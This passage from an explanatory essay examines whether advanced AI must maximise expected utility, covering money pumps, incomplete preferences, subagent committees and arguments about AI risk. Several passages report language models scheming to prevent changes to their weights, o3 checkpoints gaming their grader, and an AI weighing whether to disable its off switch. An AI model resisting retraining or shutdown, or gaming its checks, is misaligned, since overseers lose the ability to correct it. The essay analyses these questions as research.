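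Copying causes another problem, because a program can misjudge what its copies will do. Suppose two identical copies of the parcel program must each send a van down one of two roads, and a road jams if both vans use it. Each copy might reason that the other has a 50% chance of choosing the left road. But if the copies have the same information and nothing random happens inside them, they will always make the same choice and cause a jam. Each copy got the odds wrong by treating the other's choice as independent of its own.

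An agent can also be better or worse off because of what kind of mind it is. Anna Salamon, known for her work at the Center for Applied Rationality, gives several examples in the discussion under her essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and someone on a strict diet may lose control of what they eat, so neither can always choose the option that scores highest by their own goals. An agent may gain friends and resources by adopting ethical rules those friends care about. Salamon also imagines a mind whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics. Supervising other minds takes a lot of resources, so it might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general and leave them unsupervised. If so, a maximiser might deliberately fill the world with minds that don't share its goal.

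One commenter replied to Salamon that people mistake VNM rationality for a specific mental architecture, when the test is roughly whether anyone can trap the agent into a guaranteed loss. An agent can care about how its own mind runs and still pass. That seems right as far as the axioms go, but another commenter pointed out that once utilities can cover anything, including the agent's own ways of thinking, the agent no longer has to want resources or continued operation.

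One version of expected utility theory, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, places the agent inside the world. It treats actions, states of the world and consequences all as propositions, which can be true or false. An agent can then have beliefs about its own actions, and it only has to rank scenarios that it considers possible. So at least part of the trouble with embeddedness comes from how von Neumann and Morgenstern set the problem up, and doesn't count against expected utility theory in general. The time and computation that thinking takes remain a problem in both versions.

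### Other forms a mind could settle into

Salamon suggests that being a VNM maximiser may be one of several patterns a mind can grow into. She compares the VNM theorem to physics problems that assume frictionless planes. The maximiser is stable under the theorem's simplifications, but other patterns may be stable under different ones. People and AI systems can also take a pattern as a role model. Someone who believes that rational people calculate expected utilities will practise doing so and get better at it, and someone who admires a different pattern will get better at that.

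Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect. Salamon asks whether they do this because any sufficiently smart mind would, or because they were trained on many stories and forecasts about AIs that do. The second explanation fits a view that Anthropic has found useful, in which a language model is like an actor or author who can portray a huge range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Researchers could test this explanation by training similar models with and without such texts and comparing how they respond to a threatened change to their weights. If the models are imitating these texts, their scheming could still be harmful, but it would be poor evidence that all capable minds converge on one form.

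In reply to Salamon, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised the difficulty that, other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will affect it more than one that also cares about, say, leaving humans in control. If winning means affecting the distant future, the single-minded agent wins almost by definition. Byrnes doubts, however, that smarter agents must become single-minded through reflection. An agent that wants to be honest will judge any plan to rewrite itself by its present wants, so it will usually rate a plan to stop caring about honesty badly. Omohundro's explanation of why a maximiser protects its utility function would then apply to other kinds of value too.

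Salamon said she didn't know whether there are other stable patterns, and that she would want a demonstration of one. Her tentative example is a market economy, which becomes better at shaping the world without a fixed utility function. She doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but she knows of none for how a maximiser would stop parts of its own processor from acquiring new goals either. She added that other stable kinds of mind might be just as deadly as maximisers.

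### When an idealisation is good enough

The general defence against all these criticisms is that every idealisation is false in detail. Physicists ignore friction and still make good predictions, but they can say when it is safe to do so. A hockey puck that starts at 10 metres per second and slows by 0.1 metres per second each second still has 98% of its speed after crossing 20 metres of ice, so they can ignore friction there, but a crate sliding over carpet at 2 metres per second may stop within half a metre. The defence works for AI only if someone can show that real systems are close enough to utility maximisers for the model to predict their behaviour well.

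One test is to vary something that shouldn't matter to a maximiser with the supposed goal. In the mazes, straight-line distance should not have mattered once the number of steps was fixed, but it did. Another test is to give a system more time or computing power and see whether its choices come closer to maximising one fixed utility function. If they do, and the remaining errors shrink steadily, limited computation acts like friction. The Sokoban network's improvement with extra time is a small example, though it shows only that the network got better at pursuing a known goal. To test the effects of embeddedness, researchers could compare a system's choices when thinking uses little energy with its choices when thinking drains its battery, or see whether it behaves differently when it is told that copies of it face the same decision.

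How small the errors must be depends on the prediction. The parcel program would switch from the drone to the van if its utility for delivery tomorrow were only about 5% higher. But the prediction that it will try to avoid losing parcels would hold even with a far larger error.

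## The view that pursuing goals is enough for the argument about risk

If a prediction holds despite large errors in the utility function, it may not depend on a utility function at all. Some people who worry about AI have concluded that most of their own predictions don't depend on one. They no longer claim that advanced AI will be a VNM maximiser, but they still reason about it as an agent that wants things and makes plans to get them.

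DragonGod, the pseudonymous writer who opened the LessWrong discussion of why people focus on expected utility maximisers, planned to work on AI safety despite calling arguments for catastrophe that rest on such maximisers "mostly disconnected from reality". DragonGod suspected that nobody knows a training method that selects for maximisers, and pointed to humans as minds that pursue goals without being maximisers. DragonGod also warned that these arguments may do harm, because readers who notice the flaws in them may dismiss the danger as well.

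DragonGod thought instrumental convergence applied to any system that pursues goals, which was one reason for the remaining worry. Another was selection, since AI systems that seek power may be more productive and will be better at spreading themselves. The third was that many competing AI systems could produce a world that nobody wants, in which humans gradually lose control or even die out.

These arguments assume different amounts of agency. The instrumental convergence argument assumes a system that can plan. The selection argument applies even to systems that don't want power. If investors keep only the trading programs that end each year with the most capital, the surviving programs will be good at accumulating capital, however they work internally. Competition can go badly even if no AI is a VNM maximiser or has goals of its own. Each firm may have to hand over more decisions to AI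 because its rivals have done so, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

### Caring about the future

In the discussion under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes proposed that instead of saying a system acts somewhat like a VNM agent, people say that it cares about the future, and that they replace "exactly like a VNM agent" with caring only about the distant future. "Caring" about something here need only mean that the system's choices depend on it.

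Pursuing goals is a different property from maximising utility. The VNM axioms require consistent preferences but don't restrict what those preferences are about. A translation program whose preferences concern only the accuracy of its current sentence could satisfy all four axioms without having any preferences about the future. Someone who chooses as Allais described violates the axioms but may care a great deal about the next thirty years. Unlike the program, that person would have a reason to gather resources or avoid being stopped.

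Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argued that Yudkowsky's case for utility maximisation assumes that an agent's preferences are about how things end up. In the earlier example, a customer pays a penny for each swap of pizza and finishes with the original slice. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, the pennies have bought entertainment. We can call the trades a loss only if we know that the customer cares about the pizza.

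Byrnes's vocabulary also gives a simple explanation of why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and he thinks this implicitly teaches them to want to stay that way. A model with such a desire about its own future has a reason to resist retraining, though something else it cares about may override that reason.

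### Caring about how things happen

An agent can care about both the results it gets and how it gets them. Byrnes's example is an AI that wants there to be many paperclips and wants humans to remain in control. Suppose it gives a plan one point for every thousand paperclips, plus 500 points if its operators can shut it down at every stage. One plan disables the off switch and makes 1,000,000 paperclips, so it scores 1,000. Another leaves the switch working and makes 900,000, so it scores 900 + 500 = 1,400. The AI chooses the second plan, while an AI that counted only paperclips would choose the first.

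The 500 points in the example have to depend on the whole course of events, not just the final outcome. An AI that cared only about humans ending up in control could lock them away somewhere safe, take power itself, and hand it over years later.

An AI that scores plans with points can still be a perfect VNM maximiser, because its points can serve as utilities for whole courses of events. So we can't infer from an AI's consistency whether it will leave the switch alone. Whether it does also depends on the weights. A plan that disabled the switch and made 2,000,000 paperclips would score 2,000, so the AI would choose it.

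### Whether one concern squeezes out the other

Byrnes doubts that reflection must make smarter agents single-minded. He is unconvinced by the argument that virtue and docility become vague when examined closely, while the state of the distant future is easier to define. He thinks people often talk about "optimisation pressure" as if it were a force acting on the AI from outside, when an AI will optimise only what it wants to optimise. They also imagine that the AI treats its other concerns as rules and looks for loopholes in them, whereas someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one.

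A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that such concerns may not survive when an AI builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same, but one that is merely averse to committing murder itself needn't pass on the aversion, just as someone who hates touching insects can get somebody else to pick them up. This is a good objection to preferences about the agent's own conduct. It is weaker against the wish that humans stay in control throughout, because that wish isn't limited to the AI's own actions, so a successor that seized control would violate it too.

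Byrnes takes the pressure from competition more seriously. He concedes that single-minded agents have an advantage, as in the example above, where leaving the switch alone cost 100,000 paperclips. He hopes that people will avoid building such agents or will limit the resources they can gather. He also expects one AI to become dominant before this competition has gone on for long. He is confident that an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of John von Neumann, in constant contact, could stop anyone from building a rival, even though von Neumann cared about more than the distant future. That answer works only if one system gets far ahead. If many AI systems share power for decades, the pressure continues, which is the situation DragonGod feared.

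Training may push in the same direction, if it favours systems that pursue reward and nothing else. Byrnes thinks the reward functions that engineers normally use do carry this danger. He hopes to find others, based on how the human brain develops compassion, that would avoid it. The o3 checkpoints that increasingly followed their grader fit his concern, though they may also have had other goals.

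### Whether useful AI needs goals

Even if advanced AI systems don't maximise utility, the argument for risk still assumes that they will pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) distinguished two reasons for believing this. One is that a system's intelligence is enough to show that it has goals, and the other is that people are particularly likely to build systems that have them. He rejects only the first. The second is a claim about what developers will do, so we can test it by looking at what they build.

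In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) described how AI could be very capable without having open-ended goals. He proposed that AI could develop as a growing collection of services, including services that create new services. By his definition, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. Google's translation system, for example, had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and making it more intelligent would not have widened that goal.

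Drexler's argument uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis, accepted by many people who worry about AI, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superhuman intelligence can have the goal of finishing one small task. But the task must limit the time and resources the system can use. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, remarking that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The task "Find the best move you can in ten seconds on this computer" sets both limits.

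Drexler also observed that a system which acts only once can't reveal inconsistent preferences, so it meets the VNM conditions trivially. A strict maximiser can therefore be harmless. A group of maximisers also doesn't have to behave like a single maximiser. If one program proposes designs and another looks for faults in them, their aims conflict in a way that benefits the user.

He did not claim that a world of AI services would be safe. People keep useful software and pay for more of it, so the collection of services would tend to preserve itself, improve and acquire resources, even if no part of it planned to. Someone could also use the services to build a dangerous agent, or agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident.

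Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than a single independent agent. But developers now also run language models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, which supports the second of Shah's reasons. Relying on services alone also poses a problem, because running a company for years means repeatedly choosing the next task based on how the last one went. If an AI makes those choices, it is pursuing a long-term goal, and if people make them, they may be slower than competitors who let an AI do it.

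Even if AI systems have long-term goals, it may not follow that they will try to take power from humans. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this inference requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes.

### Whether great capability brings the maximiser back

Other critics think the weaker view concedes too much. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI would have to do things like found innovative companies and run them for years. Random actions would never achieve this, and he thinks there are only two ways, in practice, to explain how an AI could find the right ones. Either it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about, or it imitates people. He attributes the abilities of current language models almost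 entirely to imitation, which would explain why they are not ruthless, since most of the people they imitate aren't either.

Byrnes doesn't think imitation can take AI all the way to superintelligence. In the comments he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. If they had developed new science and technology by the time someone opened it, they must have had some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that the original human texts would matter less and less over time.

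One commenter objected that people invented writing without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to make discoveries too. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating someone who has learned a subject, but not at imitating how that person learned it. This is a claim about particular systems and might not be true of better ones. The same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. If it is now responsible for more of what models can do, then by Byrnes's reasoning the danger is closer than he supposed, unless the goals that models pick up from human text survive the extra training.

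An AI like the one Byrnes fears could make many mistakes and violate the VNM axioms. Another contributor to DragonGod's discussion gives utility maximisation a more central role, saying that it captures the essence of choosing actions for their consequences, and that a mind made up of several competing parts still gets most of its ability from choosing this way. This is a reason to expect very capable systems to be good at finding actions that lead to chosen results, but a weaker reason to expect consistent choices between gambles, which a minimax chess program doesn't need.

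### Five inferences to check

People often draw the following conclusions about advanced AI from the VNM model. Some of them need much less than the model, and some need more:

- It will resist being shut down. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a system can have a reason to resist without satisfying the axioms. The paperclip AI above has such a reason, but its wish for humans to stay in control can outweigh it.
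- It will protect its goals. Byrnes's point about honesty applies here: a system needn't be a maximiser to reject changes that would frustrate its present wants. There are exceptions. People sometimes try to change their own values, and a commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* imagines an obedient language model that retrains itself towards a new objective because someone told it to.
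- It will seek resources. This depends on whether more resources would help with its goal by enough to justify the effort of getting them. For Drexler's translation system they would be a waste of time, however consistent its preferences were.
- It will trade everything off against everything else. This does depend on the axioms, because continuity gives everything a price. A goal-directed system could have an absolute priority instead. One commenter describes a parent who tries above all to minimise the number of their children who die, and considers other things only to break ties. Such preferences can satisfy the other three axioms. But almost everything a parent does changes the risk to a child slightly, so ties would hardly ever occur. Real parents get round this by ignoring very small risks.
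- It will never be satisfied. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that one does. If making a spare raises the probability to 99.99%, it adds 0.0009 to the AI's expected utility, so an AI with no other concerns will make the spare and then consider another. If the wire for each spare costs it 0.001 in utility, it will stop at the original paperclip. So a VNM maximiser can be satisfied if effort costs it something, and a less exact system might simply treat 99.9% as certain, as people often do.

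## Whether avoiding needless losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

The coherence argument starts from the mathematical premise that if no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" in support of this premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems and argued that none of them proves the premise.

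### What the cited theorems prove

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| VNM theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | A utility function fits the agent's choices |
| Savage's theorem | Similar axioms, without probabilities given in advance | A utility function and a set of degrees of belief together fit the agent's choices |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | If those beliefs break the laws of probability, some set of bets that it will accept is certain to lose |
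| Complete class theorem | Every result of every policy already has a utility | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities |

If an agent breaks one of the axioms of the VNM theorem or Savage's theorem, no utility function fits its choices, but it doesn't follow that the agent will ever lose anything. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities can still have any preferences.

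The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relied on, comes closest. Suppose the parcel program must choose a vehicle before it knows the weather. A drone scores 10 on a dry day and 0 in rain, a van scores 6 either way, and a bicycle scores 5 on a dry day and 3 in rain. The van beats the bicycle in either weather. The drone is best if the chance of a dry day is above 60%, and the van is best if it is below that, but the bicycle is never best, whatever the probability. The theorem generalises this pattern to any number of circumstances, for agents that can also choose between policies at random.

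The scores that the theorem assigns to results are already utilities. The proof treats each policy as a point, with its utility in each circumstance as a coordinate. An undominated policy lies on the outer edge of the set of points, and the slope of a flat surface touching the set there gives the probabilities. If the agent can't rank all the results, it has no single set of scores, so the proof has no points to use. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent needs complete preferences, because it assumes them.

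That leaves money-pump arguments, which aren't theorems, because they need assumptions about how an agent chooses when it faces a series of offers. The most thorough set is in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), which defends all four axioms, starting with completeness. His arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the VNM theorem needs all take completeness as given. His argument against cycles of preference doesn't, and neither does his argument for a weaker version of independence, which only forbids reversing a preference when the same third option is mixed into both sides. Thornley's conclusion that the other arguments fail if the one for completeness fails is therefore slightly too strong.

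### Ties and gaps

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and completeness rules out gaps. This was a reply to the argument that completeness is trivial, because an agent offered two things has to take one of them, and we can call it indifferent if it has no preference. Someone offered either of two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, is indifferent between them, so if we add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one. Someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but adding a dollar to the egg may not help them decide. If so, they are not indifferent. They have a preferential gap, and their preferences violate completeness.

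The difference can show up in behaviour. Someone with this gap might sometimes take the egg and sometimes the album, and still do so after we add the dollar, but would always take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. It starts with the egg and knows that it will face up to two choices:

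1. It can keep the egg, which ends the trading, or swap it for the album.
2. If it swapped, it can keep the album or give it back for the egg and pay a dollar.

The agent could accept both swaps, since neither goes against its preferences. It would then have A− when it could have kept A, so accepting both is a dominated strategy. But its preferences also allow it to refuse either swap, whereas the pizza customer with cyclic preferences wanted each trade.

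Thornley suggested that such an agent follow a rule of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it gives up the egg at the first choice, the rule forbids taking the egg minus a dollar at the second, so it keeps the album. It ends up with the egg or the album, and it likes neither less than what it started with.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule did force it at the second choice to take X when it preferred Y. The rule must have excluded Y because the agent prefers some option Z that it turned down earlier. Since it prefers Z to Y and Y to X, it also prefers Z to X. Both options at the second choice are therefore worse than Z, and an agent that foresaw this would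 have taken Z.

An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still end up with A−. Thornley attributes this loss to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That seems right, because even a perfect maximiser can sell a lottery ticket that goes on to win.

### An attempt to supply the theorem

One commenter tried to prove the missing theorem in steps. If an agent's preferences are intransitive, a trader can lead it through a cycle of trades. If it can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent will have no reason to refuse. The argument then uses the complete class theorem to get from transitive and complete preferences to expected utility maximisation.

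Thornley answered that the circle of trades rules out only cyclic preferences, and that transitivity requires more than avoiding cycles. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can tell one from three, and prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming the kind of cycle the trader needs.

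Another commenter found a money pump for a related case. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, leaving the trader a dollar ahead. Thornley agreed that this works, but it doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and C, because a dollar may not be enough to make that agent trade A for C. So the proposed theorem still needs completeness, and free swaps can't establish completeness if the agent keeps track of what it has turned down.

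The first commenter then asked for an example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Someone replied by asking what "incoherent" meant, since the discussion would be circular if it just meant "not maximising expected utility". Part of this dispute is about words. No utility function fits an agent that follows Thornley's rule, so the agent is incoherent if "coherent" means maximising expected utility, but it is coherent if the word means undominated. The premise of the coherence argument is false for this agent under either definition, because the agent can fail to maximise expected utility without losing anything.

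Other commenters thought that an agent with a preferential gap is barely different from a maximiser, since it lacks only a tie-breaker. Thornley accepted this for an agent with a single gap, but an agent can have many. For example, an agent might prefer one basket of fruit to another only if it holds more of one fruit and no less of the other. It would then have no preference between five apples with one banana and one apple with five, six or seven bananas. We could turn it into a maximiser by telling it how many bananas an apple is worth, but it doesn't need to know this to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley also accepted that developers who just try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a maximiser. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a powerful agent of another kind will later turn itself into a maximiser to avoid losses.

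### Whether past choices should matter

Gustafsson discusses a policy much like Thornley's rule and rejects it. He argues that once the agent has given up the egg, the egg is a sunk cost. The only options left are the album and the egg minus a dollar, and the agent has no preference between them, so it is hard to see what would be irrational about choosing either. He assumes in general that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

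An agent that accepts this can still escape the two-step pump by being cautious. It can't rule out that it would later choose A−, and swapping offers nothing that it likes better than A, so it keeps the egg. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer pump in which caution itself costs money. The agent again starts with the egg, and it can stop at any of four points:

1. It can pay one dollar and keep the egg, or continue.
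2. It can pay two dollars and keep the egg, or continue.
3. It can take the album, or continue.
4. It can take the album and pay a dollar, or keep the egg for free.

Suppose the agent's gap between the egg and the album is wide enough that a difference of a dollar or two doesn't make it prefer one to the other. At the fourth point it might choose either option. At the third, continuing might leave it with the album minus a dollar and can't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would take the album. At the second point it is therefore choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and might choose either. So if it continues at the first point, it might end up with the egg minus two dollars, and it can't get anything it prefers to the egg minus a dollar. It therefore pays the dollar at the first point, although it could have kept the egg for free by continuing every time.

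Thornley's rule also blocks this money pump. An agent that has turned down the album won't take the album minus a dollar, so at the fourth point it keeps the egg. It also won't pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. Continuing therefore can't leave it with anything worse than what it has refused, so it has no reason to pay at the start. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans except when they prefer to depart from them, but he denies that rationality requires this.

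He may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is about what AI systems will do. A programmer can give a system a memory of the options it has turned down, whether or not philosophers think it should care about them. The system would have no reason to delete the rule, since the rule protects it from losses and never makes it act against its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that rationality doesn't require coherence.

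Thornley stated his rule informally. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, made it precise for agents that plan several steps ahead. At each point, the agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and follows any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, and extended the result to decisions that depend on chance. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

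A remaining worry is that the agent's past choices will accumulate until it behaves just like a maximiser. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan. That seems right for an agent that can foresee all its choices. But Petersen also proved, for cases without chance events, that agents who later meet options they had never thought of will always keep some of their preference gaps, however many choices they face.

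### Committees with vetoes

Groups often behave like an agent with gaps in its preferences. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagined a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't trade one topping for the other. Wentworth calls the members subagents. Each has an ordinary utility function, but no single utility function captures the committee's behaviour, because the committee keeps whichever of the two toppings it already has.

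Wentworth argued that a committee like this, with enough members, can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The preferences over pepperoni and mushroom need only two members, and more complicated preferences need more. He thought people might also work this way, with several competing wants that can each block a decision.

The committee never makes a trade that leaves it worse off, but it can miss a gain. Suppose it has the egg and expects to be offered first the album for the egg, then the egg plus a dollar for the album. A member who cared only about the egg would veto the first swap, so the committee would never get the dollar. Wentworth later changed his mind because of a related problem that Nate Soares had raised with him. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that the members of such a committee would do better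 to sign a contract that fills in the missing preferences.

In their example, John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 1 for anchovy and 3 for pepperoni, and David's are 1, 3 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

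If the pepperoni offer comes three times as often as the anchovy offer, the same contract makes David worse off, and his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. But they can fix this by randomising. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. David's average is then 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

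Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences like these are unstable, and that a system will tend to commit itself to something closer to a utility function. They presented the argument as a sketch and listed its weak points. For instance, it assumes that John and David agree on which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley focused on that last point. A committee that looked ahead while trading would see that taking anchovy would let it swap for pepperoni later, so it could accept both swaps and get the improvement without a contract. A committee that didn't look ahead would miss out on the pepperoni without knowing it, so it would feel no pressure to change. The contract therefore helps only if something far-sighted sets the preferences of something short-sighted. Thornley conceded that a designer, or perhaps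 the training process, could do this.

Even then, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent with a gap between A and B is equally likely to be in either of two situations. In one, choosing B would lead to an improved A, and in the other, choosing A would lead to an improved B. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so it gains nothing from a firm preference between A and B. Contracts can also fail when a choice is irreversible. If John and David are dying on a desert island and a boat has room for one, neither has much reason to agree that the other should always get the place.

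Wentworth's original real-world example was a financial market. Suppose one trader wants mainly gold and another wants mainly shares. Which of them is richer depends on how prices have moved, so the same offer at the same prices might lead the market to buy gold after one history and shares after another. The market can't move from one distribution of wealth to the other, because somebody would have to give money away. Yet markets are the standard example of something hard to exploit. A commenter who searched the economics literature found no general proof that markets lack a utility function, so the example is less secure than it sounds. Wentworth and Lorell later turned it into a challenge to economists, arguing that if a market lacks a utility function, someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts that would give it one.

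### Groups that care about fairness

Wentworth's committees don't face lotteries, so they can't be used to test the independence axiom. Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* tests it with the example of a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. If those are the only options, they choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far better than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the chance of moving to California already favours Bob.

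When Alice and Bob count equally, Garrabrant's way of combining their wishes amounts to multiplying their expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose that Alice gives Atlanta 10 and the other two places 5, while Bob gives Atlanta 1, Boston 4 and California 10. Atlanta then scores 10 × 1 = 10 and Boston scores 5 × 4 = 20, so the couple chooses Boston. Now suppose they have an 80% chance of going to California and must choose where to go otherwise. Choosing Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 6 and Bob 8.2, for a score of 49.2. Choosing Boston gives them 5 and 8.8, for a score of 44, so they now choose Atlanta. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their choice, which violates independence.

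A trader could exploit the couple if, once the job fell through, they considered only the two remaining cities. They would then pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Gustafsson's version exploits couples who foresee their later choices. They know that if the job falls through, they will be offered a free switch to Boston and will accept it. To prevent this, they pay a penny now to make Atlanta binding, although they could have had Atlanta for free if they had trusted themselves to refuse the switch.

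Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They still want to go to Atlanta after the job falls through, because they care about how things would have gone for Bob if he had got it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, connects this answer to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. An agent can therefore avoid being pumped either by satisfying independence or by keeping to its plans and letting its choices also depend on what is no longer possible, which philosophers call resolute choice. The essay also claims that agents who merely predict their own later choices are safe from money pumps, but the couple who pay to make Atlanta binding are such agents.

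*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, rejects the same condition, his Decision-Tree Separability, arguing that an agent can have reason to care about branches that didn't happen. However, resolute choice is more demanding than Thornley's rule. Someone with a gap between egg and album never has to refuse anything they want, while a resolute agent may have to refuse Boston even when Boston is the remaining option it most wants. The couple avoid this only if they want to be fair to each other, and in that case a critic can say that "Atlanta after a fair gamble" is a different outcome from plain Atlanta. If the outcomes are described that way, the couple may not violate independence.

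Giving up completeness can also make independence harder to keep. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that independence can conflict with the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Suppose the agent that ranks baskets only when one has more of one fruit and no less of the other can have either one apple and one banana for certain, or a coin toss that yields four apples or four bananas. It prefers neither four apples nor four bananas to the mixed basket, so by this principle it shouldn't prefer the coin toss. But the usual way of modelling incomplete preferences, which respects independence, ranks the coin toss higher because it gives two apples and two bananas on average. The paper proves that this conflict arises whenever preferences are incomplete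 over a rich enough range of options.

### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

The coherence argument assumes that a money pump exists for every way of breaking the axioms, and that a capable AI system won't keep accepting the losses. The first assumption alone would not show that capable AI systems obey the axioms. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued against both assumptions.

Among the money pumps, Bales concentrates on the one for continuity, where Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump. Someone who would never risk sudden death for a second candy bar, however small the risk, violates continuity. They will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, and just as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. They get a little of what they paid for each time, so the loss isn't guaranteed, though the payments may look foolish. Bales doubts that an AI would have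 to avoid such payments, or that anyone could easily profit from them.

Bales then considers the forecast that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will remove whatever makes a system exploitable. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards keep voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and has preferences about more of them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. He regards these as hints, since boards and animals are not much like advanced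 AI.

His main argument weighs the benefits of perfectly consistent preferences against the effort of achieving them. A money pump does no harm unless someone operates it, and that trader must know the agent's preferences, have the goods to trade and want to exploit it. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to liars, to people who threaten it, and to investors who understand the stock market better than it does. Teaching it finance might therefore protect it better than the same work spent on making its preferences perfectly consistent. The computation needed for exact maximisation also counts against it.

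An AI that designs its successor faces a further loss. Suppose the AI has the pizza customer's cyclic preferences, which include preferring mushroom to onion. To make the successor's preferences consistent, it must change at least one of these, perhaps so that the successor prefers onion to mushroom. The successor will then pay to swap mushroom for onion, which is a worse outcome by the first AI's preferences.

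Bales's point about traders doesn't cover every kind of waste. In Omohundro's example of two programs sharing memory, nobody exploits the system, but it runs more slowly than it could until it moves memory to where it helps most. A developer would notice and fix that. The fix requires only a consistent rate of exchange between memory and running time, not a ranking of everything the system could be offered. This fits the weaker claim, which Bales thinks may still hold, that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility in the situations they often meet, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. They might remain inconsistent about trades that nobody offers them.

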